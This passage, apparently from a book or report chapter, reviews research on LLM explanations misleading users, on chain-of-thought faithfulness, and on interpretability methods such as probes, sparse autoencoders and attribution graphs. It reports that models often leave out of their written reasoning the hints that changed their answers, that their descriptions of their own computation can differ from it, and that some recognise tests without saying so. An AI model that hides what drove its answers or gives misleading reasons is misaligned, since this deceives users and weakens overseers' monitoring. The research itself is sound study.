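In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an explanation but could not work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of each person's questions correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

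The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning (which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users), an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other published figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
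| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown the raw reasoning made just as many correct judgements, though mainly because they accepted more of the right answers. No group did much better than chance. People shown the two-sided explanation rejected the most wrong answers, but only about six more in every hundred than people shown the answer alone, which is a small difference for groups of this size.

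The researchers also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47%, for people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 41%, for those who saw both sides. The experiment therefore shows that a one-sided argument makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, but not that explanations leave people worse off than no explanation.

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found the same thing in a larger, preregistered experiment. Their 320 participants read a few facts about a person and decided whether that person had passed a school course or earned more than a certain income. They saw an LLM's prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy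 (p = 0.44), but people who saw them followed the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The text appeared word by word, and people could not answer until it had finished, which made it harder to skip. Even careful reading would not have helped much, because a reader could check that an explanation quoted a student's study time correctly but not whether the student passed.

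Explanations can mislead experts in training too. For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (73% of cases) and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations can also make people too quick to reject ideas. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on an experiment in which people screened ideas with AI advice. Those who read narrative explanations were especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including ideas that an expert panel thought should go forward.

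### More text and less

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of an AI's reasoning people saw in a preregistered experiment. The 559 participants each solved ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning beside it, and one saw the full reasoning before the answer.

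People with the summary solved no more problems than people with the answer alone, but they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. People did worse with the full reasoning than with the answer alone when the reasoning came from an open-weight model that produced a lot of it. All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. Pleasantness predicted this overestimate better than trust did, and Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people think they have understood a problem because the text is easy to read.

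Raw reasoning is often hard to read because it isn't written for people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared how well several kinds of reasoning text worked for training models and how easy people found them to read. DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning improved the models most, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most tiring. They found summaries and explanations written afterwards much easier. The LSAT-style experiment suggests, however, that people can like an easier text without being helped by it, so ease of reading alone isn't enough reason to prefer short explanations.

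In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants spent on the explanations. Explanations may still reassure people who hardly read them, as the mere presence of evidence reassured some people who tested Magentic-UI.

### Six layouts for the same reasoning

The layout of an explanation may matter as well as its length. In their experiment, Lim and colleagues compared six layouts, using correct solutions and versions with one planted error. The layouts included plain step-by-step text, which works through the problem; Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out; Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions; and Buffer of Thoughts, which fits the problem to a general template.

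| Layout | Most helpful overall (votes out of 50) | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

The other two layouts, a direct answer and separate attempts with a majority vote, each had a false-alarm rate of 12.5% and received three votes in total.

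The counts give weaker support than the percentages to Lim and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer layouts that make them worse at checking. Plan-and-Solve was the favourite by two votes, and its higher false-alarm rate comes from three extra answers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42 by Fisher's exact test). People's preferences also sometimes matched how well a layout worked. Least-to-Most got the most votes for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong, and it was the second-best layout for that.

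The difference in finding the faulty step is harder to dismiss. The last column leaves out people who missed the error or could not locate it. When they are included, people found the faulty step in 21 of 24 cases with plain text and 12 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve. With every layout, people suspected a problem in at least 92% of the faulty solutions, so the layout mainly affected whether they could locate it. A plan may make this harder because each step appears twice, once in the plan and once in the solution.

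The experiment has other limits. The participants were students recruited through announcements in a researcher's classes. Each student checked the same problem in all six layouts, some with errors and some without. Someone who had seen a correct version could therefore notice that a later one gave a different number, without following its reasoning. The researchers planted errors in factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so those two layouts had a different mix of errors from the others. That difference doesn't affect the comparison between plain text and Plan-and-Solve.

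### A reason or a confidence figure

A system can show its estimated probability for each answer instead of a reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in experiments with university students.

The first experiment separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. When they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but their accuracy did not improve, at 48.8%.

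In the next two experiments, each group of 20 students saw one kind of support. The AI was right on six of ten questions. The researchers counted how often students accepted its right answers and how often they "recovered" from its wrong ones by rejecting them and choosing the right answer.

| | Visual puzzles: right answers accepted | Visual puzzles: recovered from wrong answers | LSAT questions: right answers accepted | LSAT questions: recovered from wrong answers |
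| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written explanation by an LLM | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students recovered more than twice as often with probabilities as with a written explanation, but recovery rates across the four kinds of AI support did not differ significantly (p = .055), and neither did overall accuracy. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the two groups may have seen different wrong answers. A full list of probabilities also shows which answer came second, giving a student who doubts the first answer another to consider, which a single score such as "92% confident" would not do.

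In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch made much stronger claims about these results. They described a "Persuasion Paradox" and wrote that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from AI errors". In the current version, now subtitled "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", they describe the gap in recovery only as a finding about this sample. That reading fits the data better, because the LSAT results go in the opposite direction.

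On the LSAT questions, students who saw the LLM's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 55.5% for those who read explanations by human experts. Only the group with the LLM's explanations beat the LLM's own score of 60%. The probabilities were less useful here because the LLM often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Even students with the best support failed to correct more than half of the LLM's errors.

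These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which used similar questions and found no benefit. That experiment deserves more weight because it was preregistered and had seven times as many participants. However, its participants read the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, rather than an explanation of an answer. An explanation that covers only why one option follows from the passage may be easier to test than an account of everything the model considered.

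Cohen and colleagues also considered using the probabilities without showing them to anyone. For the puzzles, software would keep the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise use the student's answer. They calculated that this rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. They did this afterwards with the same students' answers, so the rule needs a fresh test.

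### Explanations that people can operate

The most encouraging results come from explanations that readers can click through. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain text with three interactive formats. One of its school maths problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The plain version works through the problem in paragraphs. One interactive version is a graph that shows each quantity in a box and each calculation as lines between boxes, so that 10 tiles and 6 inches lead to 60 inches, then to 5 feet, and then to 50 square feet. If a faulty version turned 60 inches into 6 feet, the reader would see the mistake on a single line between two boxes.

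The other formats present the steps as coloured text, one at a time, or as lines of simple code. All three show the problem and a short summary of its numbers beside the explanation and give each quantity its own colour.

The analysis covers 125 students, who each judged ten explanations in one format. They found the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph, 66.1% with plain text, and about 80% with each of the other two formats. They also judged more explanations correctly with the graph (85.6% against 73.5%). This second result is much weaker than it looks, because nine of the ten explanations were wrong, so a student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than any group. Each student saw only one correct explanation, so the experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms.

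Finding the exact step that went wrong is stronger evidence, because general suspicion isn't enough to locate it. However, the statistics need checking, because Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test result for accuracy, finding the step and time taken, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. In their separate comparisons of each interactive format with plain text, people were better at finding the step with the interactive formats, and time taken did not differ significantly. Each format changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the graph, the colours or the summary helped most.

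Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried a similar idea with less success. His system divides the reasoning into steps that each state a goal, the assumptions behind it and a result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on, or correct it and have the model redo the rest. Eighty people each checked four solutions to maths problems, two of them wrong, either in this format or as ordinary step-by-step text.

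People rated the new format more useful than ordinary text (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But people who read it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary text, and only 13 of 37 ever recognised a wrong solution, compared with 24 of 43. Both differences could be chance, but neither suggests that the format helps people catch errors. One likely problem is that the model's output is about three times as long, because each step repeats whatever the reader needs to check it.

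### What a reader can check cheaply

An explanation may help only when a reader can check it with little effort, which would explain much of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, and that people verify when it is easy enough.

In the tile problem, the reader has every number and can check a line of the graph in seconds. An LSAT passage likewise contains everything needed to test the argument. In the visual puzzles, readers had to match a description in words to a grid of shapes. The physics and chemistry exam questions were too hard for the participants to solve, and reading an explanation could not confirm whether a student had passed a course. In these last cases, people could judge little more than whether the explanation sounded right. In a related finding by Palod and colleagues, reasoning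 and summaries seemed to help most when participants were familiar with a problem, and two-sided explanations when they were not confident of solving it.

The idea doesn't explain why summaries failed to help people with LSAT-style problems. The experiments also differed in what people thought they were doing. The students who used the graphs had to find a faulty step, and nearly every explanation contained one, while the people who read persuasive explanations only had to make a decision. People who aren't looking for a mistake may never start checking, just as people in the meal photograph experiment could ignore explanations once they were deciding for themselves.

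Whether an explanation helps also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a one-sided argument has the same effect here as it had on the exam questions, so that teachers accept 14 percentage points more of the right totals and 5 points more of the wrong ones. If the ticket agent gets 95 of 100 totals right, teachers will accept about 13 more right totals. At five minutes per needless check and $30 an hour, that saves about $33. They will also accept an extra 0.25 wrong totals on average, which costs about $62 at $250 each. The explanation would therefore lose money even though teachers would make more correct decisions.

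Nearly all the planted errors were visible on the page, such as a wrong sum, unlike the ticket agent's unstated assumption. One of the nine kinds of error that Zhou and colleagues used was a missing step, but they found no significant difference between formats for any single kind. A graph of the teacher's total would leave out residency even though every line in it was correct.

An argument against the answer would be more useful to the teacher if it raised the question of residency, which the teacher can answer immediately from memory. But people shown a list of weak objections could learn to ignore the serious ones.

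### Dark patterns and pitfalls

Explanations can make people accept wrong answers, either by accident or by design. A dark pattern is a design, such as a hidden "cancel" button, that deliberately steers people towards choices that benefit the company at their expense. An explainability pitfall is an explanation that unintentionally misleads people, like the agent's numbers that people trusted because they looked intelligent.

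Suppose the ticket agent recommends a $4 audio guide for every child and, without any evidence, describes it as "what most schools choose". This is a dark pattern if the seller told the developers to use the phrase, and a pitfall if the model came up with it because it had learned to write like an advertisement. In either case, the teacher reads the same sentence and may lose $200.

Marusich and colleagues came close to testing a deliberate version with an extreme style that included exaggerated and manipulative language. This style did not significantly reduce accuracy. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this needs a separate test.

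Personalisation is harder to classify. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, point out that designers increasingly fit explanations to each user's criteria to make them easier to use, but that this can also steer people's decisions, especially if the explanation is plausible but inaccurate. For example, a teacher who cares about the budget might read that a total is "the best value for your class". The developers may have wanted only to help, but if they know that such sentences make people accept wrong totals and keep using them because sales rise, the effect is difficult to call a pitfall.

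Users may disagree about who is to blame when a chatbot's response is manipulative. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) presents a study in which 34 regular chatbot users compared manipulative responses with ordinary ones and discussed who was responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign for a model's response than for a button on a website, because somebody must have designed the button but perhaps nobody wrote or approved the particular sentence. An experiment can compare people's decisions with and without an explanation to show whether it steers them. To show that a company intended that effect, investigators would need its instructions to the model, its test results and its reasons for keeping the text.

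## Whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation

Investigators asking why the ticket agent wrote "what most schools choose" might start with the model's chain of thought. It comes before the answer, it is in ordinary language, and models usually do better on hard problems when they write one, so it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it examined presented chain of thought as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

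### Text trained for other purposes

A model produces its chain of thought in the same way as its answer. It computes each new piece of text from everything written so far, and nothing forces the words to describe that computation. Models first learn to write reasoning by imitating human-written text. Developers then often train them further by rewarding correct final answers. Young (2026) points out in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that rewarding the answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to stay readable or accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from such rewards alone, wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read.

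*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which readable reasoning can fail to match the computation. No single test detects all three. First, a model may settle on an answer and then produce plausible reasons for it. Researchers look for this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, a model may need to write something to have room to calculate, even though the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers test for this by changing or removing parts of the text and checking whether the answers get worse. Third, the exact wording may carry information that a person reading for meaning would miss. If so, rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model less accurate.

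### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compared a model's description of its arithmetic with what researchers could see of the computation. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku, since replaced by Anthropic, add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They read its activations, a method the next section explains, and found two calculations running in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, the other worked out the last digit (5, because 6 + 9 = 15), and together they gave 95.

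When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing them.

The description is a valid way to add, so it would not harm a user who only wanted to check the sum, but it could mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a model with a poor estimate might just as easily get 105.

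The model gave this description after it had answered, but Anthropic also examined reasoning written before an answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote a step taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found activity in the model that matched that step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

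The method revealed only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the model may have done a calculation that the researchers didn't find. The addition result is stronger because they found a different calculation from the one in the model's explanation.

### The hint test

It took researchers hours to understand what they found for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most tests of faithfulness therefore use only the model's text, and the hint test is the best known. It could work like this with ticket prices:

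1. Ask the model which of four totals is right for a class visiting from Ohio. It chooses $1,787.20, the correct price without any discount.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "An expert on museum prices believes the answer is $1,537.20."
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the expert. If it says only that the children qualify for a discount, the case counts as unfaithful, because the hint changed the answer and the reasoning gives a different cause.

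The score is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a researcher asks 100 such questions. The model gives the same answer both times on 65 of them, changes to some other answer on 5, and switches to the hinted answer on 30. Only those last 30 count toward the rate. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 18 of them, the rate is 18/30, or 60%.

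Models can also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the hint may not have caused every switch. If 3 of the 30 switches would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning in those 3 doesn't mention it, the rate should be 18/27, or 67%, instead of 18/30, or 60%. A low rate shows that the reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer, but even when the rate is high, the rest of the reasoning may be inaccurate.

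### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the study found the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater detail was not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. Developers have since replaced both models.

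Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam-style questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly related to model size.

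Young scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table gives both scores for the five hints written as text, but not for the sixth, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
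| --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data with the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the reasoning appears almost perfectly faithful under the phrase search but unfaithful nearly half the time under the judge. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so a chain of thought that repeated the professor's opinion and then argued for the same answer on other grounds could pass the phrase search and fail with the judge. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the definition of faithfulness used to calculate it.

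The same problem affects comparisons over time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model, so the higher score isn't good evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

Evidence about the newest commercial models comes mostly from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The companies measure faithfulness differently, and neither publishes a full set of tests.

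Researchers are also trying to train models to reason more faithfully. *Position* (2026) suggests changing the factors in a question that the model described as decisive in its reasoning, then rewarding the model if its new answer fits that reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each such method targets one measure of faithfulness and may not improve others.

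### Predicting a model from its explanation

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because hints mislead better models less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

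gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when chains of thought replaced explanations written for users. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information an outsider would not have.

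Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models were wrong about what it would choose in the next case. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

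This is good evidence that explanations often identify what a decision depends on, which may be all a user needs, but weaker evidence that they describe the model's computation. For example, the explanation "I carried the 1" would help an observer predict a model's sums, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku added in a different way. The observers were also language models, and people might find the same explanations less useful.

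### When a task needs the written steps

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the hint test makes written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so its reasoning need not mention the hint. But when a calculation is too long for the model to do all at once, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. METR suggests thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about how the model reasons. Its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it leaves some things out.

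In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's written reasoning affected its chance of reaching its original answer. They stopped the reasoning just before a step, let the model finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached that answer. They then repeated this from just after the step. The step's "advantage" is the second proportion minus the first. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model looked for a mistake in the position of a point raised the proportion from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. A very similar earlier step, in which the model checked how it had set up the problem, had no effect.

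The results partly support METR's argument. Nearly every solution to hard competition problems contained at least one step that clearly changed the odds, while solutions to easy school problems contained one less often. Hints made such steps less common. When Du and colleagues asked a model to judge people's behaviour in everyday disputes, 58% of its responses contained such a step, but only 15% did when the question included a hint. The hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, even if the reasoning later mentioned the hint.

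In one set of solutions, only about 2% of the steps changed the odds of a correct answer. Some of the other steps may still have been necessary. If a model always gets a necessary sum right, writing the sum down doesn't change the odds, so that step's advantage is zero.

It was also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. When other language models tried, the best scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Training helped them find the important steps in wrong solutions, but much less in correct ones. A user who wants to check the line that decided the answer will probably have the same trouble. The models that wrote the reasoning were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so the figures may differ for commercial models.

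METR's argument also covers fewer tasks as models improve, because newer models may not need written reasoning for tasks that earlier models could do only with it. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

The argument is least reassuring for a choice like the one that misled the teacher. An agent might need written steps to plan a day for 56 people around buses, lunch and feeding times, but it can pick one of two prices on a page without them. Its written reasoning could therefore easily leave out why it picked the resident price.

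### What users receive

Most of these studies used the model's full reasoning, which users of commercial products often can't see. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, software built on Claude never receives the raw chain of thought, but it can receive a summary written by a different model. On the newest Claude models the summary is off by default, so users see no reasoning unless the developer turns it on.

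OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning of its hosted models to developers either. Developers get summaries only if they request them, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*. The company's open-weight gpt-oss models do provide raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the full text.

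Companies have reasons to withhold a model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

A summary of a model's reasoning is one step further from the computation than the reasoning itself. According to Anthropic's guide, the model doing the reasoning never receives the summary, so the summary can't have influenced the answer. It can also omit information. For example, if the full reasoning mentions a hint in 70% of cases and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, users will read about the hint in only 56% of cases.

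Users who see only the answer learn even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme case was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning contained the words 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did. The search probably exaggerates the gap, because it counted common words such as "source" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by accident in a long text. But chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

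If the teacher asks afterwards why a child's ticket cost $25.95, the model will write a new explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about its sum. To find out whether the explanation is true, someone would have to compare it with the model's internals.

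## Reading a model's internals and showing them to users

A model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for it, called activations. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers.

The reason the ticket agent wrote $25.95 is somewhere in lists like these, but nobody could find it by looking at the numbers, so researchers have to translate them. They can predict one property at a time from the numbers, split the numbers into recognisable parts, or trace how those parts lead to an output. A newer method trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

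### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts one property from a list of activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the ticket agent's model represents the children as New England residents. The researcher collects texts about visitors from New England and from elsewhere, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits this formula to the labelled examples:

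p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W has a row of weights for each possible answer, and b has one adjustment for each answer. Wh + b gives each answer a score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

With only three activations, h might be (2, 1, −1). If the weights are (0.5, 1, 0) for "New England" and (0, 0.5, 0) for "elsewhere", and b is zero, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

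The 0.82 means, roughly, that the activations look more like those from the New England examples. It doesn't mean that the children have an 82% chance of living in New England, or show that the model used the information. The ticket page mentions New England residents, so the activations would probably contain something about residency even if it had no effect on the price.

A probe can also work well on one kind of text and fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes for detecting when a model recognizes that a prompt is a test but doesn't say so. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.5, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. Another scored 0.93 on one set, but its median was 0.49.

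### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher needs to know what to look for before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large collection of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first line turns the activations h into feature strengths f, and ReLU replaces every negative strength with zero. The second line adds up the active features' patterns to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

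‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared reconstruction error, and λ is the penalty for each additional feature used. Developers often replace the feature count with a smoother penalty, such as the sum of the features' strengths, because it is easier to train with.

Suppose h is (2, 1, −1) again. A "ticket price" feature with the pattern (1, 0, −0.5) and a strength of 2 contributes (2, 0, −1). A "child" feature with the pattern (0, 1, 0) and a strength of 0.9 contributes (0, 0.9, 0). Together they give (2, 0.9, −1), which has a squared error of 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the two active features add a penalty of 0.2, so the total is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. A third feature could remove the error but would raise the total to 0.30, so training favours leaving it out.

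The penalty makes the output short enough to study, but it also makes an SAE discard some of what the model computed. The discarded part could be what led the model to choose one price over another.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which ones led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drawing the connections between features and the answer as an attribution graph. For one prompt and one token of the model's output, the graph links the prompt's tokens to features, features to later features, and features to the output token.

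The researchers first train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the same activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the activations entering part of a layer and predicts what that part will produce. Its features can therefore stand in for that part of the calculation. The strength of each link is then simple:

A = a × w

Here a is the strength of the earlier feature and w is the weight of its connection to the later one. The contributions from all the links into a feature add up to its total input. In the ticket price example, using invented figures, a "resident" feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 might contribute 3 to a "write $25.95" feature, a "child" feature 0.5 and an "ordinary price" feature −1, for a total of 2.5. The resident feature would then have the largest effect.

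In a real example, a small model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph showed one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the player's name to basketball. When the researchers suppressed the features on either path, the output changed a lot but the features on the other path changed much less, as expected if the two paths were separate.

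The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Software removes the weaker parts, but the trimmed graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. Trimming also loses information. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 out of 1 for how much of the important input it accounted for, and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

The graph also describes a substitute for the model. When the transcoder's features replaced the original parts of the small model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half the test cases. To draw a graph for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the features miss as "error nodes", so the substitute's output matches the model's exactly. But the substitute may still produce that output in a different way, and the error nodes are unexplained.

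Researchers from five organisations have since reproduced and extended this work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare it to biology, because a model's mechanisms, like those of a living thing, emerge without anyone programming them.

### How researchers label features and test the labels

A feature is identified only by a number until someone names it. Ameisen and colleagues named each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, the words it made more likely, and the features it connected to. They sometimes started from labels written by software, but generally found human labels more reliable.

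They also group similar features under a single label, which can make a graph look tidier than the model is. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player's name.

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to write the labels, then scores the labels. In a common test, another model gets a label and has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. The difficulty depends on the other texts. With the label "prices", a model could easily tell a text about ticket prices from a passage about volcanoes, but that wouldn't show whether the feature stands for the resident price or the ordinary one.

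Researchers can test a label more directly by raising or lowering the feature's strength, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. For the 36 + 59 example from the last section, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would give. The labels were useful, but they predicted only the first result.

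For the ticket agent, a researcher could suppress the "resident" features and see whether the model then wrote $30.95. If it did, that would be good evidence that residency affected the price. If not, the label might be wrong, or other features might have led to the same answer.

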